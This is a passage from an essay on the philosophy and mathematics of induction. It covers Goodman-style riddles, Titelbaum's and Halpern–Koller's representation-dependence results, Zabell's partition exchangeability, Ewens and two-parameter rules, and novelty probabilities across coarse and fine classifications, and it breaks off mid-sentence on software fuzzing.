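Goodman discussed only a few theories of confirmation, all by his contemporaries. Titelbaum proves something similar for any relation of *evidential favouring*, which holds when evidence e favours hypothesis h₁ over hypothesis h₂. He assumes that the same evidence cannot favour both h₁ over h₂ and h₂ over h₁, and considers two further conditions.

Titelbaum proved that no relation of evidential favouring can meet both of two conditions. The first is that the relation goes beyond entailment, so that evidence e sometimes favours hypothesis h₁ over hypothesis h₂ even though the three are logically independent. The second is that the relation treats permuted predicates alike, so that if it holds for three statements, it still holds after we exchange some predicates throughout them. Suppose that such an exchange swaps h₁ and h₂ and leaves e equivalent to the original.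 Then e can favour neither hypothesis, because otherwise it would have to favour each over the other.

One of his examples shows how the proof works. Someone draws a ball from a well-shaken urn with balls numbered 1 to 10. The evidence is that the number is between 1 and 5. One hypothesis is that the number is odd, and the other is that it is between 4 and 7. Three of the five remaining numbers are odd and two are between 4 and 7, so the evidence seems to favour "odd".

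We can remove the difference by dividing the possibilities more finely. Among the numbers that fit the evidence, 1 and 3 fit only "odd", while 4 fits only "between 4 and 7". We split 4 into "4 with a scratch on the ball" and "4 without a scratch". Then we exchange 1 with the scratched 4, 3 with the unscratched 4, and 9 with 6, and leave everything else in place. This turns "odd" into "between 4 and 7" and vice versa, and leaves the set of possibilities that fit the evidence unchanged.

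We still need a language in which this is an exchange of predicates. We can let F but not G apply to the scratched 4, the unscratched 4 and 6, G but not F apply to 1, 3 and 9, and both apply to 2, 5 and 7. Two more predicates distinguish the possibilities within each group, and each applies to both members of an exchanged pair or to neither. Four predicates have sixteen combinations, of which we have used nine. We can fill the other seven by splitting 8 and 10, which fit neither the evidence nor either hypothesis. The predicates are then logically independent, and exchanging F and G exchanges the two hypotheses. A relation that treats permuted predicates alike therefore cannot favour "odd".

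In the general proof, Titelbaum again splits possibilities until the numbers match and then chooses predicates so that exchanging two of them exchanges the hypotheses. To cover every case, Titelbaum assumes that there is always another independent property with which to split a possibility. Refusing to count a scratched 4 and an unscratched 4 as two possibilities on a par with 1 and 3 would give the ten numbers a special status that does not come from the evidence. Titelbaum concludes that evidence can favour a hypothesis in this way only with the help of something else, such as a preferred language, a list of special properties or a set of prior probabilities.

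The theorem also covers many pairs of hypotheses that exclude each other, but not pairs in which one or the other must be true. In such a pair, the possibility to which all the predicates apply falls under one hypothesis and would have to move to the other, but exchanging predicates never moves it. So the theorem does not apply directly to "the next animal is of a new species" and "the next animal is of an old species". To cover that pair, we would also have to require that the relation treat a predicate and its negation alike. But the theorem does apply to "the next animal is a crow" and "the next animal is of a new species", because neither is true if the animal is a magpie. The traveller's record cannot favour either of these hypotheses unless she gives some properties a special status.

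Titelbaum thinks the best objection is that his languages are very simple, with no relations between individuals and no words such as "all" or "some". He shows how to accommodate relations, but not all the other structures that evidence might have. Someone could therefore hold that evidence favours hypotheses only when it is more complex, for instance when it involves equations with adjustable parameters. Titelbaum replies that creatures with only simple evidence would then have no basis for any prediction that went beyond logic. That consequence seems hard to accept, but it does not refute the view. He leaves open whether the theorem extends to richer languages.

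### Halpern and Koller's theorems

*Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* (Halpern and Koller, 2004) reaches a similar result for methods that produce probabilities. It begins with maximum entropy, a rule that selects the most evenly spread probabilities consistent with what we know. If we know nothing about an object and our only word is "colourful", the rule gives "colourful" a probability of 1/2. If we instead have the words "red", "blue" and "green", and "colourful" means that at least one of them applies, seven of the eight possible combinations are colourful, so the probability is 7/8.

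A similar thing happens if we learn that half of all birds fly. With the predicates "bird" and "flies" there are four possibilities, and maximum entropy gives "bird" a probability of 1/2. With "bird" and "flying bird" there are only three, because a flying bird must be a bird, and the probability of "bird" is 2/3.

Halpern and Koller define an inference procedure as a method that takes statements about probabilities and selects some of the probability functions that satisfy them. Its conclusions are the statements that are true of every selected function. Logical entailment is the procedure that selects all the functions. A procedure is *representation independent* if its conclusions still hold after any translation into another vocabulary that preserves all the logical relations between events. A procedure is *essentially entailment* if the most it can add to logical entailment is to turn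 a bound such as "at least 0.3" into "more than 0.3".

They prove that a representation-independent procedure is essentially entailment whenever we start only from statements that something is certain. An example with colours shows the idea of the proof. Suppose that, without any information, the procedure gave "colourful" a probability of at least 1/10. Now take a vocabulary with eleven mutually exclusive colours. We may translate "colourful" as "red" and "not colourful" as "not red", since this preserves the logical relations. Red must then also have a probability of at least 1/10. The same applies to the other ten colours, so the total would be at least 11/10, which is impossible. With enough colours, the argument rules out any lower bound above zero. Applied to "not colourful", it also rules out any upper bound below one for "colourful".

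The traveller's record of 20 animals consists of plain facts, which neither entail that the next animal is of a new species nor rule it out. A representation-independent procedure can therefore conclude only that the probability of a new species lies strictly between 0 and 1.

Halpern and Koller summarise a broader result in their abstract by saying that any representation-independent procedure that ignores irrelevant information is essentially entailment. The theorem behind this uses a demanding condition that they call *robustness*. A robust procedure must draw the same conclusions in our old vocabulary after we add a statement that links it to a new vocabulary but doesn't constrain the old probabilities. Under mild assumptions about the information it can handle, every robust procedure is essentially entailment, whether we start from plain facts or from probabilities.

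In 1995, Halpern and Koller claimed this for representation-independent procedures that met a weaker condition about irrelevance, but Manfred Jaeger showed that the claim was wrong. Halpern and Koller's 2004 paper describes a counterexample of the kind he had in mind, a procedure that is representation independent but that nobody would want to use. If all we know is that some event has a probability of at least 1/4, the procedure concludes that the probability is at least 1/3. Otherwise, it concludes only what follows logically from what we know.

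They also prove that no representation-independent procedure can treat unrelated matters as independent by default. Goodman's predicate S gives a short way to see why. Suppose we know only that a certain marble has a probability of 1/3 of having come out of the bowl by VE Day, and let r be the probability that it is red. By default, its colour is independent of the date. But translating R as S preserves all the logical relations, so S must be independent of the date too. Up to VE Day, R and S apply to the same marbles, so if both are independent of the date they must have the same overall probability, r. The definition of S then gives

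r = r/3 + 2(1 − r)/3,

which makes r equal to 1/2. Nothing in the argument depends on the colour being red, so blue and green would also have a probability of 1/2 each, and the total for three colours that exclude one another would be 3/2.

Halpern and Koller think these results support the view that the choice of representation carries information, including the biases of the person who chose it. But they do not think every dependence on representation is acceptable. They imagine two agents with different sensors, and therefore different vocabularies, who have not yet observed anything. It would be odd if the agents reached different conclusions about the distance to a tree merely because their sensors differed, and changed their minds when they swapped sensors.

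As a compromise, they propose that a procedure should give the same answers under a restricted class of translations. We might be willing to replace "colourful" with "red, blue or green", but not "red" with "sparrow". To construct such a procedure, they start with probability functions that agree across all the acceptable vocabularies before any information comes in, and then update them in ways that preserve the agreement. One of their procedures also treats unrelated matters as independent by default.

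This is sensible when we know which translations are harmless, such as from feet to metres. But someone has to choose which translations to allow, and sometimes that choice is the problem we were trying to solve. If the traveller knew whether she could replace "magpie" with "black-and-white animal" without losing anything important, she would already know whether to sort by species or by colouring.

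### Probability functions and the rules that generate them

The compromise works because Halpern and Koller distinguish two senses of "probabilistic inference". In the first, we start with a probability function that already covers the events in question and revise it as observations come in. In the second, we start with some information and a list of possibilities, and a rule must generate probabilities from them. Their negative results are about the second.

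Once a probability function is defined on events, describing those events differently does not change their probabilities. Suppose someone who has seen the ninety-nine red marbles gives a probability of 0.95 to the hundredth being red. If she learns to speak in terms of S, she will give 0.95 to its not being S, because these are the same event, and she will accept the same bets as before. Halpern and Koller note that if two probability functions match under a translation that preserves logical relations, they still match after we revise both on the same evidence. By contrast, the rule c* gave red a probability of either 100/101 or 1/101, depending on the vocabulary.

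This makes Goodman's riddle less damaging but does not solve it. Someone else could have a probability function that gives red a probability of only 0.05 after the same ninety-nine marbles, and redescription would not change that function's results either. In Titelbaum's view, prior probabilities play the same role as a preferred language, since they also make some predicates more projectible than others. He accepts the consequence that two people with the same evidence may reasonably disagree.

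A probability function also covers only the events it is defined on. If it gives "colourful" 0.7, a function for a finer vocabulary must divide that 0.7 among red, blue and green, but any division is allowed. It could give red 0.5, blue 0 and green 0.2, or it could give all 0.7 to blue. Redescribing the original function does not determine the split. So a traveller who has never thought of pandas cannot get a probability for them by translating the probabilities she already has.

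A person's *credence* in an event is the probability she gives it. For novelty probabilities, it matters whether a credence is in a fully specified event or comes from applying a rule to a classification. Suppose the traveller has a credence of 0.1 that the next animal will belong to a species zoologists recognise but she has not yet recorded. Her credence stays at 0.1 if a companion sorts the same animals by colouring, because the companion's scheme does not change which animals belong to such a species.

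De Morgan's rule, by contrast, needs no list of kinds in advance. It gives a probability of 1/21 to a new species if she sorts by species, and 1/21 to a new colouring if she sorts by colouring. Suppose that all crows are black, all magpies black and white, and all grey herons grey. Then any animal with a new colouring must belong to a new species. If she accepts both figures, she gets the strange result that an animal of a new species with a familiar colouring, such as a black-and-white giant panda, has probability zero.

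## Zabell's theory of kinds without names

Even if the traveller knows none of the local species, she can ask how likely it is that the fifth animal she meets will be the same kind as the second, or that the twenty-first will be a different kind from all of the first twenty. Zabell proposes building the theory of prediction on questions like these. The theory assigns probabilities to the ways the times of observation could be grouped by kind, without naming the kinds.

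### Grouping the observation times

The ten observations used earlier were 5, 2, 6, 1, 2, 3, 5, 1, 1, 2. Kind 5 appeared at times 1 and 7, kind 2 at times 2, 5 and 10, and so on. If we write down only the times, we get

{1, 7}, {2, 5, 10}, {3}, {4, 8, 9}, {6}.

This is a partition of the numbers from 1 to 10, meaning each number belongs to exactly one group. It does not include the names of the kinds. If we renamed kind 1 as 2, kind 2 as 3 and so on, with kind 6 becoming 1, the sequence would read 6, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 2, 2, 3, but the partition would be the same.

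A *random partition* is such a grouping treated as the uncertain quantity. An observer can list every possible grouping in advance without knowing any of the kinds. One observation has one possible partition, two have two, three have five, and ten have 115,975. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, calls the objects "delabeled" because the observer identifies each one only by when it first appeared. Each new observation either joins an existing group or starts a new one, and starting a new group means that a new kind has appeared.

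Ordinary exchangeability applies to sequences of named outcomes, so partitions need their own version. Suppose the last of the ten observations had come first and the other nine had each come one step later. The partition would then be {1, 3, 6}, {2, 8}, {4}, {5, 9, 10}, {7}, which still has two groups of three, one of two and two of one. *Partition exchangeability* requires any two partitions with the same group sizes to have the same probability. Ten observations can form groups of these sizes in 12,600 ways, all of which must be equally probable. There are only 42 possible lists of group sizes for ten observations, so the observer has to choose 42 probabilities instead of one for each of the 115,975 partitions.

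### Why the counts of counts matter

The *counts of counts* are the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once, the number that have appeared exactly twice, and so on. For the ten observations, they are 2, 1 and 2. They contain the same information as the list of group sizes. The first count is the number of singletons in the Good-Turing estimate.

We can also apply partition exchangeability to a die, whose faces we know. Under this condition, a sequence of throws keeps its probability if we reorder the throws or exchange the faces. For example, 6, 4, 6, 4, 4, 5, 1, 2, 5 must be as probable as 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, because in both sequences one face appears three times, two appear twice and two appear once. This is a natural condition for someone who has no reason to treat any face differently from the others.

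Johnson and Carnap made the stronger assumption that a face's probability depends only on its own count and the total number of throws. But for Zabell's die, which favours one unknown face, the other faces' counts matter too. If face 1 has come up 20 times in 100 throws and face 2 has come up 40 times, the estimate for face 1 should be 0.12. The λ-continuum gives (20 + λ/6)/(100 + λ), or about 0.198 if λ is 6, whatever the other faces' counts are.

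We were told something special about this die but nothing about a particular face, so our beliefs still treat all six alike. Treating the kinds alike therefore does not justify ignoring how often the others have appeared. Jaakko Hintikka and Ilkka Niiniluoto later relaxed the assumption by letting the prediction also depend on how many kinds had not yet appeared. Zabell sees no clear reason to stop there. In his view, partition exchangeability alone captures complete ignorance about the categories, and any further restriction assumes something about them.

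### Kingman's representation theorem

In 1978 the English mathematician J. F. C. Kingman proved a theorem that describes every exchangeable random partition. The theorem applies when the partition could continue forever and the probabilities at successive steps are consistent with each other.

In a paintbox process, someone picks a paint at random at each observation time from a box with fixed proportions. The probability of picking each colour equals its share of the box, and all the times with the same colour form a group. If the shares of the recurring colours add up to less than one, the rest of the box contains so many shades that none of them ever comes up twice. According to Kingman's theorem, every exchangeable random partition is a mixture of paintbox processes. An observer whose beliefs satisfy partition exchangeability therefore predicts as if paints were being picked from such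 a box and she were uncertain only about its proportions.

The theorem lists the proportions from largest to smallest and doesn't specify which colour has which share. This makes it useful to the traveller, who can't have an opinion about how common pandas are but can have one about how common the most common local species is, or the second most common, whatever they turn out to be. Listing by size also avoids the problem that infinitely many named kinds can't all have the same probability, because the total would be either zero or infinite.

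Under the theorem, a kind that appears in an endless sequence of observations appears either only once or infinitely often, so a second appearance shows that it will keep recurring. Zabell connects this with Price, who thought that the first appearance of an event gives no reason to expect it to recur regularly. A species that the traveller sees forty times before it dies out fits neither case, so a record that includes extinctions needs a different model.

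### The Ewens rule

Kingman's theorem does not tell the observer what to believe about the proportions. One answer comes from Carnap's λ-continuum, if we hold λ fixed and let the number of possible kinds, t, grow without limit. With equal weights, a kind seen n_j times in N observations has a probability of

(n_j + λ/t)/(N + λ).

As t grows, λ/t shrinks to nothing and the probability approaches n_j/(N + λ). Each unseen kind has a probability of (λ/t)/(N + λ), which also shrinks to nothing. But if k kinds have appeared, there are t − k unseen ones, and together they have a probability of

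((t − k)/t) × λ/(N + λ),

which approaches λ/(N + λ). For the ten observations, with λ at 1, the unseen kinds have a combined probability of about 0.015 if there are six possible kinds and 0.086 if there are a hundred, and the limit is 1/11, or about 0.091.

Writing θ for λ, we get a rule with no list of kinds in it:

- an old kind that has appeared n_j times has a probability of n_j/(N + θ);
- a new kind has a probability of θ/(N + θ).

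This is the Ewens rule, named after the geneticist Warren Ewens, who published the corresponding formula for whole samples in 1972. For an observer who starts without a list, De Morgan's rule is the Ewens rule with θ = 1.

We can use the ten observations to check that the Ewens rule satisfies partition exchangeability. With θ at 1, the denominators run from 1 to 10, whichever kinds appear. Each new kind contributes a numerator of 1, and each repeat contributes the number of times that kind has already appeared. Only the third appearances of kinds 1 and 2 have a numerator of 2, so the partition has a probability of 4/10!, or 1 in 907,200. Changing the order in which the kinds appeared can change the order of the factors, but not their product. There are 12,600 partitions with the same group sizes, so the probability of getting those sizes is 12,600/907,200, or 1/72.

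The parameter θ measures how much variety the observer expects before making any observations. The probability that the second observation will be of a different kind from the first is θ/(1 + θ). Schipper shows that bets can reveal the value of θ. For example, a ticket might pay £1 if the second observation is of a different kind from the first. If the observer values money in proportion to its amount, her θ is 1 if she considers 50p a fair price for the ticket, and 4 if she considers 80p fair.

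Zabell regards the prior behind this rule as the standard expression of ignorance about an exchangeable partition. But, like Johnson's assumption, the rule ignores the counts of counts, and its novelty probability depends only on N. In *Are Gibbs–type priors the most natural generalization of the Dirichlet process?*, De Blasi, Favaro and colleagues (2015) consider this too restrictive. They want the novelty probability to depend at least on how many kinds have appeared, since that number indicates how varied the sample is.

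Uncertainty about θ is a partial remedy. Suppose the observer initially thinks θ is equally likely to be 1 or 5. If ten observations contain five kinds, the larger value becomes more probable, and her novelty probability is about 0.27. If they contain only two kinds, the smaller value becomes more probable, and her novelty probability is about 0.10. If she knew θ, her novelty probability would be the same for both samples.

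### The two-parameter rule

Another remedy is to add a second parameter, α, which is at least 0 and less than 1. After N observations of k kinds, the probabilities are

- (n_j − α)/(N + θ) for an old kind that has appeared n_j times;
- (θ + kα)/(N + θ) for a new kind.

Here θ may be any number greater than −α, and setting α to zero gives the Ewens rule. The general rule subtracts α from the count of each of the k kinds that have appeared and adds the total, kα, to the weight for a new kind.

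Zabell characterised this rule in a 1997 paper, *The Continuum of Inductive Methods Revisited*. Bacallado, Battiston and colleagues state the result in *Sufficientness postulates for Gibbs-type priors and hierarchical generalizations*. For infinitely many possible kinds, the rule is the only one that meets two conditions: the probability of a new kind depends only on N and k, and the probability of an old kind depends only on N and its own count. Schipper's version also requires that the observer rule out no partition in advance.

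The table applies several choices of the parameters to the ten observations. The last row uses a negative α, which De Blasi and colleagues allow when θ = m|α| for some whole number m. The total number of kinds is then m, which is six here, and the row matches Laplace's rule.

| Parameters | Each kind seen 3 times | Kind seen twice | Each kind seen once | New kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1, α = 0 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
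| θ = 2.5, α = 0 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| θ = 1, α = 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| θ = 1, α = 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| θ = 6, α = −1 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Two of the rows give a new kind a probability of 0.20, but this probability would respond differently to further discoveries. If the next ten observations were all of new kinds, the probability with θ = 2.5 and α = 0 would fall to 2.5/22.5, or 0.11, because it doesn't depend on how many kinds have been found. With θ = 1 and α = 0.24, it would rise to 4.6/21, or 0.22. Finding new kinds is a reason to expect more of them when α is positive, and fewer when α is negative, since each discovery then uses up one of a fixed stock of kinds.

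These assumptions matter more as the sample grows. Bacallado and colleagues explain that the number of kinds grows like the logarithm of N when α is zero, and like N raised to the power α when α is positive. With θ at 1, a thousand observations contain about 7.5 kinds on average if α is 0, and about 69 if α is 0.5. A larger α also makes common kinds more likely relative to rare ones. A kind seen three times is 3 times as likely to come next as a kind seen once when α is 0, and 5 times as likely when α is 0.5.

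Even with two parameters, the rule uses only part of the information in the counts of counts. Suppose two samples of ten each contain five kinds, with counts of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 in the first and 2 for every kind in the second. The Good-Turing estimate is 0.4 for the first sample and zero for the second, while the two-parameter rule gives both the same novelty probability. De Blasi and colleagues accept that a rule using all the frequencies would in principle be best, but the mathematics is much harder, and it is unclear how an observer should decide what effect each frequency should have. They also point out that uncertainty about α makes the prediction depend on all the frequencies. An observer who is unsure of α would therefore generally give the two samples different novelty probabilities.

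### Reverse Bayesianism

When ordinary Bayesian learning rules out some possibilities, the odds between the rest stay the same. A discovery adds a possibility, but *Reverse Bayesianism*, a condition studied by the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø in 2013, requires the odds between the known outcomes to stay the same here too. If the traveller thought a crow three times as likely as a heron before she met the panda, she should still think so afterwards.

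The two-parameter rule satisfies this condition. The odds between two kinds with counts of 3 and 1 are (3 − α) to (1 − α). Discovering a new kind increases N and k but changes neither kind's count, so the odds stay the same. Schipper proves that De Morgan's rule, the Ewens rule and the two-parameter rule all satisfy reverse Bayesianism, but that partition exchangeability alone does not guarantee it.

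A small example shows how it can fail. A birdwatcher thinks a wood is equally likely to be either of two types. A settled wood has only two species, which are equally common. In a stopover wood, one resident species accounts for half of the sightings, and each remaining sighting is a stray whose species never returns. By Kingman's theorem, her beliefs satisfy partition exchangeability because they are a mixture of two paintboxes.

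Her first bird is of one kind, and her second and third are both of another. This pattern has a probability of 1/4 in a settled wood and 1/8 in a stopover wood, so she now gives the settled wood a probability of 2/3. The fourth bird has a probability of 1/2 of being the second bird's kind, 1/3 of being the first bird's kind, and 1/6 of being a new kind. If it is a new kind, the wood must be a stopover wood and the first bird must have been a stray. For the next bird, the first bird's kind then has a probability of zero, while the second bird's kind still has a probability of 1/2. Discovering a new kind has therefore changed the odds of the first bird's kind against the second's from 2:3 to zero.

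This change is reasonable, because she learned from the new bird what type of wood she was in, and that affected her view of the birds she had already seen. Reverse Bayesianism therefore makes a substantial assumption when it says that a discovery carries no information about how common the known kinds are relative to each other. Schipper suggests that people might reasonably violate this assumption when a discovery changes their understanding of what they already knew, and says that this doesn't happen in simple sampling. But the birdwatcher is only sampling, and she still has a good reason to change the odds.

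The Dutch philosopher Theo Kuipers proposed a rule in 1973 that also violates reverse Bayesianism, for a different reason. His rule adds a fixed number of imaginary observations and shares them equally among the known kinds, so each discovery of a new kind reduces the share of every older kind. With five imaginary observations and five known kinds, the odds of a kind seen three times against a kind seen once are 4 to 2. Discovering a sixth kind changes the odds to about 4.2 to 2. His rule does not satisfy partition exchangeability either.

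### The same-kind relation

In Zabell's theory, the prediction no longer depends on the names of the kinds or the total number of kinds. This removes the difficulty that an irrelevant predicate caused for c*. Partitions have no finest kinds to count, so learning the word "scratched" doesn't change the prediction unless the observer also starts treating scratched and unscratched objects as different kinds. Two travellers who share no vocabulary will make the same predictions if they use the same parameters and agree about which animals are of the same kind.

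People using the theory must still agree on which observations are of the same kind, because the partition, like the counts in the earlier rules, depends on those judgments. The judgments come from a *same-kind relation*, a rule that determines whether any two observations belong to the same kind without naming the kind. The theory takes this relation as given.

The relation must also be transitive, meaning that if the first observation matches the second and the second matches the third, the first matches the third. Otherwise the observations don't divide into separate groups. Resemblance often lacks this property. In a long row of colour samples, each may look the same as its neighbour although the two ends are plainly different. A traveller who groups birds by whether she can tell them apart may therefore have no partition until she draws boundaries between the shades.

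The relation must also apply to future observations because, as Goodman's examples showed, the way past animals were sorted does not determine whether the next animal starts a new group.

Carnap had considered a similar approach. Zabell reports, on information from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, that Carnap recognised the importance of cases in which the number of categories is not fixed in advance. Carnap thought they could be treated using the relation "belongs to the same species as", which would let an observer say that two animals match without any prior idea of their species. He took the idea no further because he thought the extra complexity would be premature at such an early stage of the subject. Zabell sees great foresight in the idea, since using the relation would have amounted to studying partitions instead of sequences.

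The phrase "the same species as" relies on a standard that zoologists have developed over a long time. But Kingman's theorem applies equally well to groups formed by "has the same colouring as", once the traveller has settled the boundaries between colours.

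## How merging and splitting kinds changes the chance of a new one

The traveller can group the same animals by species, by genus or by colouring, and the novelty probability can differ widely between groupings. As we saw, merging kinds 3 and 6, the only singletons among the ten observations, reduces the Good-Turing estimate from 0.2 to zero. If we merge kind 3 with kind 1 instead, kind 6 is the only singleton left and the estimate is 0.1. If we split the kinds by describing each animal in so much detail that no two match, all ten observations are singletons and the estimate is 1.

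| How we sort the ten observations | Group sizes | Good-Turing | Ewens rule, θ = 1 | Two-parameter rule, θ = 1, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Kinds 3 and 6 merged | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Kinds 3 and 1 merged | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Kinds 1 and 2 merged | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Every observation unique | ten groups of 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
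| All observations alike | 10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

Under the two-parameter rule, a merger changes the probability of a new kind only by changing the number of kinds, so all three mergers give the same probability. The Ewens rule gives 1/11 in every row. According to Balocchi and colleagues, it is the only rule in a broad family for which this probability depends solely on the number of observations.

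The rule gives a new kind a probability of 1/11 under every classification, but "a new kind" means a different event in each row, and 1/11 is not equally sensible for all of them. In the fifth row, the ten observations are all of different kinds, yet the rule still gives a probability of 10/11 that the eleventh will match one of them. With θ = 1, the rule gave ten different kinds in ten observations a probability of only 1 in 3,628,800, so an observer with any doubt about θ would have switched to a much higher value.

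### New on the coarser, new on the finer

When one classification is finer than another, their novelty probabilities have to obey one constraint. Species and genus are an example, because two animals of the same species always belong to the same genus. Suppose the next animal belongs to a new genus. It cannot belong to a species already on record, because then it would share a genus with an animal already on record. Whatever is new on the coarser classification is therefore new on the finer one. The converse fails, since a raven is a new species but not a new genus to someone who has seen only carrion crows. An event cannot be more probable than another event that includes it, so

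P(new coarse kind) ≤ P(new fine kind).

The probability of a new fine kind equals the probability of a new coarse kind plus the probability of a new fine kind within an old coarse kind. The proof does not assume exchangeability or any rule of succession, so it applies to anyone's credences, however they arrived at them.

The constraint does not directly apply to two classifications when neither is finer than the other, as when some species vary in colour and some colours occur in several species. The traveller could combine these classifications into kinds such as "grey squirrel with black fur". The combined classification is finer than both, so its novelty probability must be at least as high as either of theirs, and may well be higher. If she has seen squirrels with grey fur and crows with black feathers, a black squirrel is a new combination of a familiar species and a familiar colour.

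The Good-Turing estimate satisfies the constraint. An observation that is the only one of its coarse kind must also be the only one of its fine kind, so merging kinds can remove singletons but cannot create them, and therefore cannot raise the estimate.

Suppose again that kind 3 joins kind 1. The sixth observation is the only one of kind 3. If we set it aside and treat the other nine as the past, it is the first of its fine kind but not of its coarse kind. No other observation has this property, so the leave-one-out reasoning behind the Good-Turing estimate gives a probability of 1/10 that the next observation will be of a new fine kind within an old coarse kind. This equals the difference between the estimates for the fine kinds (0.2) and the coarse kinds (0.1).

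### One prior for two classifications

The Ewens rule with a single θ also satisfies the inequality, since it makes the two sides equal, but this equality causes trouble. At step N + 1, a new fine kind has a probability of θ/(N + θ), and so does a new coarse kind. A new fine kind within an old coarse kind therefore has a probability of

θ/(N + θ) − θ/(N + θ) = 0.

The same is true at every step, and if each event in a sequence has probability zero, the probability that any of them ever happens is also zero. The observer must therefore be certain that every new fine kind will belong to a new coarse kind, so that she will never see two fine kinds within the same coarse kind. Her two classifications then coincide with probability one.

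This is why using De Morgan's rule for both species and colouring gave the black-and-white panda a probability of zero. If the traveller meets one, she can't correct that probability by ordinary Bayesian revision.

Switching to another rule does not help if she still applies the same one to both classifications. The probability that an observation is of a new kind equals the increase it brings in the expected number of kinds. Any fixed assignment of probabilities to partitions determines this increase, so if she uses one assignment for both classifications, she gives them equal novelty probabilities before she has seen anything. The rest of the argument then follows as before. This applies to the two-parameter rule with the same θ and α at both levels, and to an observer who is uncertain about θ but starts with the same uncertainty for both classifications.

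A traveller who is equally ignorant of the local species and the local genera can't use the prior behind the Ewens rule for both with the same θ. This seems to conflict with Zabell's view that the prior expresses ignorance. Zabell could reply that the traveller isn't wholly ignorant, because she knows that each genus may contain several species. That seems correct to me, but it means that the prior cannot express ignorance about kinds in general, and the traveller has to decide which classification it describes.

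She can use the Ewens rule at both levels if she gives the finer one a larger θ. *Coagulation-fragmentation duality, Poisson-Dirichlet distributions and random recursive trees* describes a way of splitting kinds that raises θ by one and leaves α unchanged, and a way of merging them that reverses this change. For example, suppose the fine kinds follow the Ewens rule with θ = 2, and a coin is tossed each time a new fine kind appears. If it lands heads, the fine kind joins a single shared coarse kind. Otherwise, it forms a coarse kind of its own. The coarse kinds then follow the Ewens rule with θ = 1. After ten observations, the probability that the next one is of a new kind is 2/12, or 0.17, for the fine kinds and 1/11, or 0.09, for the coarse ones.

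This merging is uneven, like that of a birdwatcher who lumps about half of all species together as "small brown birds" and keeps each of the others separate.

### A model with two levels

A more natural model combines the two-parameter rule with the Ewens rule. The fine kinds follow the two-parameter rule, with θ above zero and α between zero and one. After N observations of k fine kinds, the next observation is of a new fine kind with probability (θ + kα)/(N + θ). Each new fine kind then either opens a new coarse kind or joins an old one. It opens a new one with probability

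(θ/α)/(k + θ/α).

Otherwise it joins an old coarse kind, with a probability proportional to the number of fine kinds already in it. This is the Ewens rule again, with the k fine kinds in place of the N observations and θ/α in place of θ. If we multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by α, it becomes θ/(θ + kα). The probability that the next observation opens a new coarse kind is therefore

(θ + kα)/(N + θ) × θ/(θ + kα) = θ/(N + θ).

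Suppose θ is 1, α is 0.5, and 100 observations have produced 15 fine kinds. The next observation is of a new fine kind with probability 8.5/101, or about 0.084. A new fine kind starts a new coarse kind with probability 2/17, so the probability of a new coarse kind is 1/101, or about 0.0099. The remaining 7.5/101, about 0.074, is the probability of a new fine kind within an old coarse kind. Under the model, 15 fine kinds would typically fall into about five coarse ones.

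So far we have checked only the novelty probabilities. Pitman (1999), in *Coalescents with Multiple Collisions*, proved a theorem that covers the whole model. If a partition follows the two-parameter rule with parameters α and θ, then merging its groups according to a second partition, with parameters β and θ/α, produces a partition that follows the same rule with parameters αβ and θ. Setting β to zero gives the model above, in which the coarse kinds follow the Ewens rule.

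By the theorem, we can also build the same model from the coarse level down. We first generate coarse kinds by the Ewens rule, then split each one separately by the two-parameter rule with parameters α and 0. If a coarse kind has appeared m times and its members so far belong to j fine kinds, its next member belongs to a new fine kind with probability jα/m.

Two observations are enough to check that the descriptions agree. With θ = 1 and α = 0.5, both give a probability of 1/4 that the second observation is of the same coarse kind as the first but a different fine kind. Starting from the fine level, the second observation is of a new fine kind with probability 1.5/2 = 3/4, and this new kind joins the old coarse kind with probability 1/3. Starting from the coarse level, the second observation is of the old coarse kind with probability 1/2, and of a new fine kind within it with probability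 1/2.

James (2025), in *Coagulation-Fragmentation Duality of Infinitely Exchangeable Partitions*, restates Pitman's theorem as a procedure for merging kinds and interprets the two levels as subspecies and species. When β is positive, the coarse kinds also follow a two-parameter rule, but with a smaller α than the fine kinds. If β is 0.5 in the example above and the 15 fine kinds belong to six coarse kinds, the probability of a new coarse kind is 2.5/101, or about 0.025. The model is also connected to the incompatibility result. As α approaches zero, the probability that a new fine kind belongs to a new coarse kind approaches 1, and the two classifications become the same.

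The model splits each coarse kind independently of everything else, so the fine kinds give an observer no further information about the coarse ones. A traveller who records species and genera will give a new genus the same probability as a companion who records only genera. This independence is convenient, but James describes it as a fragile exception that does not hold in a more general class of partitions. It may also be unrealistic in the field. If the traveller finds that every genus has many local species, she may conclude that the region is unusually rich and raise her probability of a new genus.

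### Species in ecology and software testing

The mathematics does not determine which level to use. In ecology, the observer usually takes the levels from taxonomy. Suppose that a light trap in a rain forest catches 200 beetles, and that 60 species, 24 genera and 3 families are each represented by exactly one beetle. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next beetle belongs to a new species is 0.3, compared with 0.12 for a new genus and 0.015 for a new family. All three may be good estimates, but they are estimates of different probabilities. A report of "a 12% chance of something new" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies that "something new" means a new genus.

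Taxonomists have not finished classifying species, so the levels are not always available to use. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) cites an estimate that Earth has 8.7 million species, of which biologists have discovered only 14%. An ecologist who catches undescribed beetles can still judge whether two of them are of the same kind, as Zabell's theory requires, but she has to make that judgment herself.

Böhme's subject is software testing. A *fuzzer* is a program that looks for faults in other software by feeding it many randomly generated inputs. If it finds no fault in a week, the tester wants to know how likely the next input is to reveal one. Böhme treats each input as an individual animal, and a second tool identifies its species by monitoring the software as it runs. Inputs belong to the same species if they share a chosen property of the software's behaviour, such as the path they take through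 the code, the place where they make the software crash, or the final output.

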